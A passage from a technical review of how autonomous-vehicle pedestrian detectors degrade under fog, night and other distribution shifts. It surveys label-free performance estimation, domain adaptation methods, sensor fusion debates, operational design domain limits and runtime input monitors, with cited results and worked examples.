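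Performance is harder to estimate for detection because a missed pedestrian has no confidence value. Suppose that in clear weather a detector reports 60 near pedestrians with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 distant ones with a confidence of 0.6, an average of 0.78. In fog it reports only the near ones, with a confidence of 0.85, so the average confidence rises even though the detector now misses 40% of the pedestrians.

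The problem is most obvious when the model detects nothing. Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025) point out in *LanePerf* that when no lanes are detected in an image, the road may have no markings or the detector may have missed them all. They trained a second network to predict the lane detector's F1 score from features of the whole image and any detected lanes. On data with unfamiliar scenes, weather and times of day, its average error was 0.117 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the true score were 0.70, an error of that size would give an estimate of 0.58 or 0.82. Such estimates are useful for choosing which recordings to label first, but too imprecise for a release decision.

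Another approach compares the model with a second one. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines a model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model and estimates performance from how closely the original predictions match the combination. This helps if the second model makes different mistakes. But if fog hides the same pedestrians from both models, their predictions match and the estimated miss rate is too low.

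### Estimates from the stability of boxes

A detector that has found a real object should place the box in nearly the same position if something irrelevant changes. *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures this by running the detector twice on each image, with some of its internal features set to zero at random in the second run. It then matches the boxes from the two runs and averages their overlap.

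To turn this average into an estimated mAP, they need labelled data with a range of difficulty. They took nine labelled vehicle datasets, made many altered versions of each, and fitted a straight line relating box stability to mAP. They then used the line to estimate mAP on a tenth dataset, and repeated the process, leaving out each of the ten in turn. The average error was 2.25 mAP points, compared with 4.46 for the confidence threshold. Guessing each dataset's mAP from the average of the other nine would have given an average error of 5.0 points, so box stability more than halves the error of the guess, while the confidence threshold hardly reduces it.

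For pedestrians, the average error over nine datasets was 3.29 points, but it was much larger on some of them. On CityPersons, a set of street scenes, the estimate was off by 6.26 points when the true mAP was only 11.8. Yang and colleagues warn that the relationship may fail when mAP is very low, because the detector misses so many objects that there are few boxes to compare. They also found only a weak relationship for single images.

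Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, use boxes that the detector normally throws away. Many detectors propose a large number of overlapping boxes, then keep the most confident one in each cluster. If the discarded boxes around a confident detection also have high confidence, the detection is probably correct. If a low-confidence detection is surrounded by equally low-confidence boxes, the detector is probably proposing boxes where there is no object. The method, PCR, fits mAP to these two signals.

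Yoo and colleagues fitted each method twice, once on images with strong edits, such as changes of colour or rotation, and once on images with simulated noise, blur, fog, snow and similar damage. Both times, they estimated mAP on unaltered real datasets. The table gives the error in mAP points, averaged over four detectors.

| Method | Vehicles, fitted on edits | Vehicles, fitted on damage | Pedestrians, fitted on edits | Pedestrians, fitted on damage |
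|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 7.6 | 11.0 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| Confidence threshold | 7.1 | 11.2 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Box stability | 4.9 | 9.0 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| PCR | 3.5 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

PCR has the lowest error in every column, but the choice of fitting images matters about as much as the choice of method. With the same detectors and real datasets, changing the fitting images doubles box stability's error for pedestrians. A developer who fits the line to artificial fog therefore assumes that artificial fog affects the relationship in the same way as the road does. This can be a poor assumption, as the weak correlation between artificial and real fog showed earlier.

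Finding out which of two detectors is better may be easier than estimating the mAP of either. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes nine slightly altered copies of each image, for example with different brightness or blur, and measures how well a detector's boxes overlap across the copies. The paper compares two detectors on 1,000 KITTI images by this score and by F1, which needs labels. Only 130 images gave a clear result, and on 95% of those the same detector scored higher on both measures. In another comparison, between a briefly trained detector and a fully trained one, the agreement was 73%.

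A stable detector can also be consistently wrong. In Manoharan and colleagues' simplified theory, a detector that finds an object with probability p in each copy gives matching results in two copies with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.58 whether p is 0.7 or 0.3. Their actual score counts two empty results as zero agreement, which avoids this problem but gives the lowest possible score to a detector that correctly reports nothing on an empty road.

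### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that no label-free method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. Even unlimited unlabelled data from the road can show only P(X), the distribution of inputs, and the same P(X) is compatible with different labels.

Suppose a camera sees distant upright shapes, and the detector reports the ones that look like people and ignores the ones that look like posts. In the validation data, half of the shapes are people. Of the people, 80% look like people and 20% look like posts, and the reverse holds for the posts. The miss rate is therefore 20%. On the road, 680 of every 1,000 shapes look like people, compared with 500 in the validation data. Two explanations fit equally well:

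| Explanation | What stays the same | People among 1,000 shapes | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The chance that a shape with a given look is a person | 608 | 64 | 10.5% |
| Label shift | How people and posts look | 800 | 160 | 20% |

Importance weighting gives 10.5%, which is right in the first case and about half the true rate in the second. More unlabelled images would not show which case holds, because they would only confirm that 68% of the shapes look like people. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about a related problem, and adds that guarantees without road labels are possible if one assumes a link between the two distributions, such as covariate shift or label shift.

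Labelling 100 randomly chosen road shapes that look like people would usually show which assumption is wrong. About 80 of them would be people under covariate shift, and about 94 under label shift.

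## How to reduce the loss of performance

Better training helps only with pedestrians who show up in the sensor data. For the others, the car needs another sensor or a lower speed. Most published research is about training.

The table lists the remedies in roughly the order a team would try them.

| Remedy | What it needs from the new conditions | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Collect and label | Labelled recordings | Rare conditions stay rare |
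| Augment or simulate | Nothing, or a description of the change | The artificial change differs from the real one |
| Align features | Unlabelled recordings | Removes differences that the detector needs |
| Train on pseudo-labels | Unlabelled recordings | The detector learns its own mistakes |
| Adapt during use | The images arriving from the road | Errors build up while the car is driving |
| Start from a pretrained model | Nothing | The model is too large for the car, or lacks the condition |
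| Add other sensors | New hardware and new training data | The sensors fail together, or disagree |
| Narrow the operational design domain (ODD) | A way to recognise the condition | The condition arrives in the middle of a drive |

Researchers usually judge a training method by three scores on the new conditions. The source-only score belongs to a detector trained on the original labelled data alone. The adapted score is for the same detector after the remedy, and the target-trained score is for one trained on labelled data from the new conditions. Together they give

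$$\text{share of gap closed}=\frac{\text{adapted}-\text{source-only}}{\text{target-trained}-\text{source-only}}$$

Unless stated otherwise, the detection scores below are mAP with a required overlap of 0.5.

### Collect and label the missing conditions

The most direct remedy is to train on labelled recordings of the missing condition, which works without assuming anything about how labels relate to images. On ACDC's night images, a segmentation network trained on 400 labelled night images scored more than twice as high as one trained on images of German streets in clear weather, though part of that gain came from training on images from the same country and camera as the test images.

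Most of the work is finding the right recordings. If 1% of a fleet's images are foggy, annotators have to go through 100,000 random images to get 1,000 foggy ones. If a weather classifier selects the images and 60% of its selections are foggy, they need to go through only about 1,700. But the classifier misses some foggy images, and these may be the ones the detector also gets wrong.

The variety of the training data matters more than the amount. In Lilja and colleagues' mapping experiments, training on four times as many frames from the same drives barely improved performance on unseen streets, whereas adding data from new places did improve it.

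Adding more data also has limits. Shapiro and colleagues added real images of bad conditions, but this closed only about 4 points of the 20.8-point gap between clear weather and night. The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* describes a long tail of settings, in which most of the data comes from a few common kinds of weather and sensor, and little or none comes from the many rare ones. No team can record every setting, so the other training methods try to work with fewer labels.

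### Augment or simulate them

Augmentation keeps the labels of the training images but alters the images themselves, usually by changing their colours, resizing them or erasing patches. It helps if it makes the network insensitive to the things that will change on the road.

*Align and Distill* (Kay, Haucke and colleagues, 2024) found that stronger augmentation, a simple step, improves performance more than many elaborate ones. Its main driving test trains on Cityscapes and tests on Foggy Cityscapes, which contains the same street scenes with artificial fog at three densities. Stronger augmentation, together with averaging the detector's parameters during training, raised the source-only score in fog by 7.2 points, without training the detector on any foggy images.

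Simulating the missing condition may help more than altering colours, depending on how good the simulation is. Hahner and colleagues added simulated fog to LiDAR training data and recovered only 1 to 5 of the more than 30 points lost in real dense fog.

Domain generalisation tries to prepare a detector for conditions from which the team has no data. In *Simulating Distribution Dynamics*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) train a detector on clear daytime driving images and imitate a gradual change in the weather inside the network. They blur the network's early features repeatedly, making the blur 1.2 times wider at each step, and train the detector to keep recognising the same objects. They report significant improvements at night, in rain and in fog over a baseline that scored 48.1 on clear days and 34.4 on clear nights. The method assumes that bad weather affects features much as blur does.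 This assumption fits fog poorly, because fog hides distant objects far more than near ones.

Other evidence for altering features is weak. Benelmostafa and Baroud (2026) compared nine such methods in *Rethinking Feature Perturbation in Single-Source Domain Generalization*, using the same small detector trained on clear-weather, non-driving images. In unseen rain, fog and snow, the unmodified detector averaged 47.1. Seven of the nine methods scored lower, and the best, their own, reached 48.7. In fog alone, only one method beat the unmodified detector, by half a point.

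When a known change of sensor causes the shift, a team can also correct the input directly. *MUSDA* (2026) moves a detector that uses both cameras and LiDAR from nuScenes to Waymo. Shifting the coordinates and removing return strength raised its score for cars from 25.8 to 44.0, with a required 3D overlap of 0.5. But the score for pedestrians fell from 17.3 to 12.2, a loss that a team would miss if it checked only the score for cars.

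### Align features between labelled and unlabelled data

Feature alignment uses unlabelled images from the new conditions to make the detector's internal features look the same in both. The common version works as follows:

1. The detector processes a batch of labelled clear images and unlabelled foggy images, and turns each into features.
2. On the clear images, the training program compares the detector's boxes with the labels and updates the detector as usual.
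3. A second, small network, the domain classifier, tries to tell from the features whether each image was clear or foggy.
4. The program updates the domain classifier to do this better, and updates the detector's feature layers in the opposite direction, so that the classifier does worse.
5. These steps repeat until the classifier can do little better than guess.

Kay and colleagues write the domain classifier's loss as

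$$\mathcal{L}_D=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[d_i\log D(\theta(x_i))+(1-d_i)\log\big(1-D(\theta(x_i))\big)\Big]$$

Here B is the number of images in the batch, θ(xᵢ) represents the features of image i, and dᵢ is 0 for a clear image and 1 for a foggy one. D is the classifier's estimated probability that the image is foggy. If D is 0.5 for every image, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

In the Ben-David bound, alignment reduces the divergence between the detector's features for the two sets of images, but it does not keep λ small, where λ is the lowest combined error a single model can achieve on both sets. Suppose people appear in 10% of the clear images and 30% of the foggy ones. If alignment is perfect, the features have the same distribution in both sets, so the detector reports people in the same share q of each. It must then be wrong on at least |q − 10%| of the clear images and |q −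 30%| of the foggy ones, and these two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points for any q. Perfect alignment therefore guarantees errors whenever the mix of classes differs between the two sets.

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* explains why performance suffers most on rare classes. Background and common objects fill most of each image, so they dominate the domain classifier's loss. The easiest way to confuse the classifier may be to move the features of rare objects closer to those of the majority. The loss also doesn't depend on the position or size of the boxes, so alignment can improve recognition while making the boxes less accurate. If the detector never proposes a box around a distant pedestrian, aligning features at later stages can't recover the missed detection.

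In Kay and colleagues' fog test, alignment alone raised the score from 59.1 to 61.7. They also found that it made training less stable.

### Train on pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label is a box that a detector, rather than a person, has drawn. The standard method uses two copies of the detector, called the teacher and the student:

1. The team trains a detector on the labelled clear images and copies it, so that teacher and student start out identical.
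2. The teacher processes a lightly altered foggy image. The training program keeps the boxes above a confidence threshold, often 0.8, as pseudo-labels.
3. The student processes a heavily altered version of the same image, with changed colours and erased patches, and learns to reproduce those boxes. It also keeps training on labelled clear images.
4. The program moves the teacher's parameters slightly towards the student's: θ_teacher ← αθ_teacher + (1 − α)θ_student, with α close to 1.
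5. After many repetitions, the team keeps the teacher and discards the student.

The student can improve because its task is harder than the teacher's. A student that has to find a pedestrian whose legs are erased may learn cues that also help it find one half hidden by fog. The method assumes that the teacher is already right most of the time.

The teacher's errors reinforce themselves. Suppose, as a simple model, that each round moves the detector's confidence in a box a fifth of the way towards 1 if it passes the 0.8 threshold, and a fifth of the way towards 0 if it doesn't. If the teacher mistakes a post for a person with confidence 0.85, that confidence rises to 0.88 and then 0.90. The confidence for a real but distant pedestrian falls from 0.60 to 0.48 and then 0.38, because the student treats every place without a pseudo-label as background. Both errors grow with each round, and nothing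 in the foggy data corrects them.

A slowly changing teacher delays this but, as *Generalization Under Scrutiny* points out, doesn't break the loop, because the detector's labels still come only from itself. A stricter threshold would reject the post, but also more real pedestrians. In practice, the correct labels and the clear images help correct some errors, so the outcome depends on whether these corrections outweigh the errors that the loop reinforces.

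In Kay and colleagues' fog results, the benefit of pseudo-labels depended heavily on the details of training. Pseudo-labels raised the score from 59.1 to 63.7, more than alignment did, and combining the two gave 63.9. When the student's images were only resized and flipped, however, the score was 52.6, well below the unadapted detector's. In another comparison, leaving the labelled clear images out of this stage of training cut the score from 64.5 to 59.3, which removed almost the entire benefit.

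### Adapt during use

Test-time adaptation updates the detector while the vehicle is driving, without the original training data. *FogTTA* (Abedi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with two models, a teacher and a student. The teacher produces the car's detections and labels each incoming image, and the student trains on a more heavily altered copy of the image using those labels. The program then moves the teacher's parameters a thousandth of the way towards the student's. At that rate, the weight on the teacher's original parameters halves after about 700 images, or one minute at 12 images a second.

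On Foggy Cityscapes, this raised the score from 56.1 to 57.6, compared with 60.8 for a detector trained on the target domain. The small gain is consistent with Kay and colleagues' results without the labelled clear images, which a vehicle adapting on the road also lacks.

The test is also easier than driving on a road would be. The detector adapts during one pass through a set of foggy training images, and Abedi and colleagues then score it on other images with the same artificial fog. This doesn't show how well the detector would work when the fog lifts, when the car sits for ten minutes behind one lorry, or after months of updates. They also plot the precision and recall of the pseudo-labels at different thresholds, which requires true labels that a car in fog wouldn't have.

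A detector that adapts on the road is no longer the one that passed the tests, which is the bigger difficulty for a safety engineer. Two cars that start with the same software would become different systems after driving different routes. A team could limit this by adapting a copy of the detector and releasing it only after it passes a fixed test set, but then the detector could not adapt to fog while the car is driving through it.

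### Start from a large pretrained vision model

A team can also start from a network pretrained on a very large and varied collection of images. DINOv2, the most common choice in this research, was trained without human labels. The team freezes most of the network, adds a detection head, and trains the head on its own labelled data. This approach relies on the assumption that the pretrained features remain useful in fog, in darkness and in a different country.

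The gains are large. In *Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained several detectors using only Cityscapes labels. The table gives the detectors' scores on artificial fog and on American daytime images from BDD100K.

| Network under the detector | Parameters | Artificial fog | American roads |
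|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an older network | – | 38.7–40.1 | 21.7–22.3 |
| DINOv2-B | 86 million | 51.8 | 43.8 |
| DINOv2-G | 1.1 billion | 57.0 | 50.7 |
| DINOv2-L with their added layers | 322 million | 61.3 | 52.6 |

None of these detectors had been trained on the new conditions. Replacing the older network with DINOv2-B roughly doubled the score on American roads, even though both detectors were trained on the same labels.

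A pretrained model also makes a better teacher, because its mistakes differ from the student's. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) trains a detection head on a frozen pretrained model using only source labels, and finds that the resulting detector labels new images better than the usual teacher, especially on BDD100K. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues used their best teacher to train a smaller student, which scored 57.6 in fog and 48.6 on American roads, both about 4 points below the teacher. So in this case, adaptation mostly means transferring a large model's knowledge to one that takes less compute to run.

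Darkness remains a problem for pretrained models. On ACDC's real images, the DINOv2-L teacher scored 70.5 in fog, 60.5 in snow and 48.2 in rain, but 38.7 at night. The scenes differ between conditions, and the foggy ones appear to be easier. A pretrained model can't detect a person who isn't visible in the dark image. Leakage is also a risk, because developers can't easily check whether a web-scale pretraining collection includes the streets in the test set.

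### How much of the gap the methods close

The next table puts the recent results side by side. All the detectors trained on clear Cityscapes images.

| Study and method | Tested on | Source-only | Adapted | Target-trained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abedi and colleagues, adapting during use | Artificial fog | 56.1 | 57.6 | 60.8 | 32% |
| Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, alignment | Artificial fog | 38.7 | 48.9 or 51.0 | Not reported | Unknown |
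| Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, pseudo-labels | Artificial fog | 38.7 | 57.4 | Not reported | Unknown |
| Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, alignment | American roads | 21.7 | 34.3 | Not reported | Unknown |
| Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, pseudo-labels | American roads | 21.7 | 47.7 | Not reported | Unknown |

(Zhang, Xiang and colleagues give both figures for alignment in fog, in different tables. Adding alignment to their pseudo-labels lowered the score to 56.0.)

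The two adapted detectors score almost the same, although one improved by 18.7 points and the other by only 1.5. Abedi and colleagues started from a modern detector built on DINOv2. Before any adaptation, it already scored higher than all seven earlier adaptation methods they list, which ranged from 28.7 to 45.5. Source-only scores vary even more widely across the literature. *Foundation Model Priors Enhance Object Focus in Feature Space* (2025) starts from 25.2 on Foggy Cityscapes, using only the densest fog for adaptation, whereas Kay and colleagues start from 59.1. Even with a 30-point improvement, the first detector would score lower than the second did without adaptation.

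Kay and colleagues traced many published gains from adaptation to unequal training. Earlier papers gave the adapted detector stronger augmentation than the source-only one, then credited adaptation for the difference. With equal training, none of the five earlier methods they rebuilt beat the source-only detector when moving from video-game images to real streets. Their own method, ALDI++, beat the next best by 5.7 points on that task, and in artificial fog it came within 0.4 points of a target-trained detector. They also found that the gap between source-only and target-trained scores shrinks as the underlying network improves, so adaptation may help less when a team already has a strong model.

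Even these results are optimistic. The research behind them used labelled data from the new conditions to choose settings and decide which version of the model to keep, as did all the other adaptation research known to the researchers. A team without such labels might make worse choices.

The average over classes also hides large differences between them. Abedi and colleagues closed 79% of the gap for riders, but only 25% for pedestrians and 14% for cars. In a test on 100 images of real rain, the student model of Zhang, Xiang and colleagues beat an earlier method by 9.5 points, about 6.5 of which came from riders and trucks. One of their versions scores a perfect 100 for buses in fog, but this reflects the small number of buses more than the quality of the detector.

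*Generalization Under Scrutiny* notes that two methods with the same mAP can fail in different ways, because the score combines finding an object, classifying it, placing the box and ranking detections by confidence. It recommends measuring these separately. It also warns that progress on artificial benchmarks often fails to carry over to shifts between real places. In Foggy Cityscapes, for example, only the fog changes, which is the ideal case for alignment, whereas moving to another city changes the streets, the cars and the mix of classes at once.

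### Cameras alone or several sensors

Another sensor can supply information that the camera lacks. Developers disagree about whether the extra sensors are worth the cost. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo's cars also carry LiDAR and radar.

The first argument for using only cameras is that more data is available. Cameras are cheap enough to put on every car sold, so a large fleet will record rare conditions that a few hundred test vehicles may never encounter. The internet also has vast amounts of ordinary video but hardly any LiDAR scans. The results for pretrained models support this argument, since the largest improvements came from networks trained on huge image collections. Each extra sensor also introduces its own shifts that the system must handle, such as a new beam layout or scale of return strength.

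The other argument for using only cameras is that sensors can disagree. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss 10% of pedestrians, independently. If the car brakes when either sensor reports something, it misses only 1% of pedestrians, but it also brakes for both sensors' false alarms. If it brakes only when they agree, it avoids most false alarms but misses 19% of pedestrians. Fusion therefore reduces misses only if the system acts on one sensor's report when the other disagrees. The system has to learn from data when to do that, and what it learned may be wrong in unfamiliar weather. For example, fog can produce false LiDAR points in front of a car while its camera shows an open road.

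Multi-sensor developers reply that no amount of data can restore light that never reached the camera. LiDAR emits its own light, and radar waves pass through fog with little loss, so these sensors can detect a person who doesn't appear in the image. They add that a system with one kind of sensor avoids conflicting readings only because it has no other kind to check for errors against. When sensors disagree, the car can at least detect that something is wrong and slow down.

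The single-sensor measurements in earlier sections support using multiple sensors at night. Mahin and colleagues' camera detectors got much worse in the dark, while the LiDAR detector in *WorkIng* did not, though its night test had fewer classes. The case for LiDAR is weaker in fog, where it also loses much of its performance. In Wang, Yang and colleagues' recordings of real fog, it still scored far higher for cars than the camera did. But the camera detector was also far behind in light snow, so part of the difference arises because it is hard to place a 3D box from an image. The evidence on glare is mainly physical, because the common camera datasets don't label it.

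None of these results comes from a fused system, so they don't show how many pedestrians both sensors miss. The camera detectors also weren't trained on data on the scale of Tesla's fleet, so the results don't refute the argument from scale. A fair test would run a fused system on the same drives with and without each sensor, in fog, at night and against a low sun, and count both misses and false alarms. It would also include a camera network trained on fleet-scale data. On present evidence, the argument for multiple sensors is stronger wherever the camera image lacks the necessary information. The argument that cameras alone are enough in other conditions is plausible but untested.

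In November 2026 Tesla began sending version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software to early users. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), a new vision encoder trained on "millions of internet videos" improved the critical intervention rate by 25 times. Neither the notes nor Tesla's announcement cites a published evaluation or gives the distance driven, the weather, the earlier version used for comparison or the definition of a critical intervention, so this company claim doesn't settle whether the encoder reduces the loss of performance on the road.

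Such a ratio can also be very uncertain. If the old version had 100 critical interventions and the new one had 4 over the same distance, the uncertainty in the count of 4 alone would allow an improvement of anywhere from about 10 to 90 times. The ratio also describes the whole driving system with a person supervising, so even an accurate ratio wouldn't show how often the cameras miss a pedestrian in fog.

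### Narrow the operational design domain

If the remaining loss is too large, the developer can stop the vehicle from driving in the conditions that cause it. Take again the road where 20% of the pedestrians appear in fog and the detector misses 7.6% overall. Suppose half of those in fog are in dense fog, where it misses 50%, and the other half are in light fog, where it misses 10%. If the vehicle never drives in dense fog, its miss rate falls to

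(0.80 × 2% + 0.10 × 10%) / 0.90 = 2.9%.

Excluding dense fog from the operational design domain (ODD) requires the vehicle to recognise it. If the vehicle fails one time in five, the miss rate is 3.9%. Fog can also form during a drive, when the vehicle can't just stop in its lane, so it needs a safe way to leave the road.

Lowering the speed is a milder restriction, and it works with any combination of sensors because it shortens the distance at which the car has to detect people. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 53 m to stop from 72 km/h and 18 m from 36 km/h. In fog with a visibility of 50 m, a pedestrian's contrast falls to about 4% of its clear-air value at 53 m and 33% at 18 m. Halving the speed therefore gives the camera eight times as much contrast at the distance where it has to detect the person. The drawbacks are a slower service and, on a motorway,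 the danger of driving at half the speed of the traffic behind.

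## How to detect shifted inputs while the vehicle is driving

A vehicle can avoid dense fog, or slow down in it, only if it detects the fog in time. A runtime monitor is a component that checks during driving whether the perception system can handle the current input. It has no labels and must assess a single car's current conditions within about a second, whereas a fleet-level shift test can compare weeks of recordings.

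### Score, threshold and response

A monitor gives each input x a score S(x), which should rise as the input becomes less like those the perception system can handle. When S(x) exceeds a threshold τ, the monitor raises an alarm and the vehicle responds. Engineers can set τ without examples of shifted inputs, such as foggy images, by using ordinary validation data and choosing, for example, the value that 1% of normal images exceed. But if the validation data contains only summer recordings, the monitor may raise alarms on ordinary winter days.

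The alarm also has to come early enough. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a one-second reaction needs 105 m to stop, and each second that passes before the alarm adds 30 m. If the car hands control to a supervising driver, the driver has to notice the alarm, look at the road and understand the problem. If that takes three seconds, the car travels 90 m before the driver brakes. A driverless car has to slow down or find a safe place to stop because no driver can take over.

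Slowing down a little is less disruptive than stopping, so the vehicle can do it on weaker evidence. A monitor can therefore have two thresholds, a low one for reducing speed and a high one for ending the automated drive. Early action matters because a score for the whole image tends to rise late. For example, a distant fog bank fills only a small part of the image until the car has almost reached it.

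### Confidence and reconstruction error

A monitor can use the detector's own confidence as its score and raise an alarm when that confidence falls. This score requires the least extra computation because the detector already produces it. But the detector outputs no confidence value for pedestrians it misses, so fog that hides every pedestrian can give the same score as an empty road.

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measured how well confidence and other scores separate clean images from damaged ones. The paper used COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and added noise, blur and similar damage at five levels of severity. It reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen damaged image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best confidence score reached only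 0.53 for the mildest damage and 0.78 for the most severe.

Reconstruction error comes from a second network, an autoencoder, trained to compress and rebuild the training images. The autoencoder should rebuild unfamiliar images poorly, so the score is the difference between an image and its reconstruction. However, fog can make an image easier to rebuild. Suppose the autoencoder always loses the same share of the fine detail. If fog reduces contrast to 37% of its clear-weather value, the squared error from that detail falls to 0.37², or about 14%, of its clear-weather value, and the foggy image scores as more familiar than the clear one.

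Models that estimate how probable an image is have a similar weakness. Becker and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models assigned a low probability to clean images of new scenes and a comparatively high probability to some damaged images.

### Distance to the training data

A monitor can detect shifted inputs by comparing an image's embedding, or feature vector, with those of the training images. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with foundation models, large pretrained networks such as DINOv2. The monitor doesn't need access to the driving network's internals, so a carmaker could use it with a supplier's closed system.

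The simplest version averages the feature vectors of the training images and measures the angle between a new image's vector f and that average f̄:

$$c(x)=\frac{f\cdot\bar f}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert\bar f\rVert}$$

A low value means that the image is unusual. A single average describes the data poorly if they form several clusters, such as city streets and motorways, because an unfamiliar image could fall between the clusters and lie close to the average. Keser and colleagues therefore also fitted models of the whole distribution. One of these, a normalising flow, learns a reversible function g that turns the training features into a standard bell-shaped distribution. The density at a new image is then

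$$\log p(f)=\log \mathcal N\big(g(f)\,|\,0,I\big)+\log\left|\det J_g(f)\right|$$

where J_g is the matrix of derivatives of g, and its determinant corrects for how much g stretches the space around f.

Keser and colleagues fitted these models to the Cityscapes training images and used the Cityscapes validation images as the normal ones. For the ACDC tests, they added ACDC's clear-weather images to both sets, which makes the monitor less likely to react merely to a different country or camera. The table gives the share of shifted images that the monitor wrongly accepted as normal when it used a normalising flow and a threshold that rejects 5% of normal images.

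| Foundation model | Weaker artificial fog | Stronger artificial fog | Artificial lens flare | Artificial rain | Real rain (ACDC) | Real snow (ACDC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, SwinB | 36% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 35% | 4% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 48% | 10% | 35% | 12% | 25% | 5% |
| CLIP, RN50x64 | 67% | 21% | 47% | 4% | 22% | 3% |
| DINO, ViT-B/8 | 52% | 9% | 33% | 0% | 58% | 34% |
| DINOv2, ViT-G/14 | 83% | 54% | 80% | 35% | 58% | 28% |

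The best monitor detected all the images with artificial rain but missed about a third of those with real rain. Keser and colleagues explain that the artificial images show drops on the lens, while the real ones show rain in the surroundings.

DINOv2 is the weakest monitor in the table, although it was an excellent starting point for detectors that had to work in fog. Both results may occur because its features stay the same when the weather changes, which helps a detector but hides the change from a monitor. A team that reuses its detector's features for monitoring should therefore test them separately for that task.

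Keser and colleagues conclude that foundation models clearly outperform other features and older methods. Their results support this better for unfamiliar objects than for weather. GradNorm, an older method that uses the driving network's gradients, missed only 6% of images with the stronger artificial fog and none with artificial rain, but missed 94% of images with artificially inserted objects. A ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet photographs missed 25% of the foggy images, while the CLIP version of the same architecture missed 53%.

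The six other older methods did much worse in the stronger artificial fog, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.69. This may be partly because most such methods were designed for classifying whole images and had to be adapted to road scenes.

### Direct estimates of image degradation

Becker and colleagues trained a monitor to recognise damage to the image and to ignore what the image shows. They attached a small network to the internal features of a standard detector and trained it as follows:

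1. The program takes two different clean photographs and damages both in the same way, for example with blur followed by compression.
2. The small network turns each damaged photograph into a vector of length 1. Training pulls the two vectors together, because the damage is the same although the scenes differ.
3. Training pushes apart the vectors of photographs with different damage, including copies that differ only by a further loss of resolution.
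4. The program averages the vectors of clean images to get a reference vector μ.

For a new image with vector z, the score is

$$S(x)=1-z\cdot\mu$$

A score near zero means the image looks as clean as the training photographs. Engineers set τ on clean validation images and may have to set it again if the camera changes.

The next table compares this score with the other monitors on the damaged COCO photographs, by AUROC.

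| Monitor | Mildest damage | Medium | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best confidence score | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Normalising flow on early network features | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Histograms of the detector's activations | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Features of an image-quality network (ARNIQA) | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Degradation score, on YOLOv10-m | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

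The comparison somewhat favours the degradation score because it was trained on damaged images, though not with exactly the same kinds of damage as in the test, while the confidence and distance monitors were trained only on clean images. The degradation score transferred well to new scenes. On KITTI's driving images, without retraining, its AUROC was 0.94 for the mildest damage and 0.99 for the most severe.

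Detection was harder in real weather. On three driving datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.97 depending on the weather, the dataset and whether training had included simulated weather, which consistently helped.

Normalising flows did best in Keser and colleagues' tests but were nearly useless for detecting mild damage in this study. The studies used different features and different damage, but the choice of normal images probably matters too. Cityscapes images all show similar streets in similar light, so fog stands out. COCO images range from kitchens to ski slopes, so a slight blur is small compared with the variety among clean images. A fleet that drives in many countries and seasons has varied normal data, more like COCO's, so a distance monitor that worked on one city's recordings may stop working as the fleet grows.

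### Disagreement between sensors

A car with several kinds of sensors can slow down when their outputs conflict, even if it can't determine which sensor is wrong. Developers of multi-sensor systems claim this as an advantage over camera-only systems.

In the earlier example, the camera misses 40% of pedestrians at night and the LiDAR misses 5%. If the misses are independent, the sensors disagree about 41% of pedestrians (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60), which is plenty of evidence that something is wrong. But if fog makes both sensors miss the same 30% of pedestrians, they agree about every pedestrian and the monitor raises no alarm.

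Sensors can also disagree when nothing is wrong with the car's view of the road, for example because of another car's reflection in a wet surface or a slight misalignment between camera and LiDAR. The threshold for flagging a disagreement therefore has to be set as carefully as for any other score.

### Whether unusual inputs are the ones that go wrong

All these scores except confidence and sensor disagreement depend only on the input. They would predict errors perfectly only if the detector failed on every unusual input and on no ordinary one. Becker and colleagues describe their score as a warning of abnormal imaging conditions rather than a calibrated prediction of failure, and point out that a detector can succeed on a degraded image or fail on a clean one.

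Of the 10,000 pedestrians in the earlier fog example, 8,000 appear in clear air, where the detector misses 160, and 2,000 appear in fog, where it misses 600. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the pedestrians in fog and 1% of those in clear air, regardless of whether the detector finds them.

| | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,880 | 542 | 29% |
| Not flagged | 8,120 | 218 | 2.7% |

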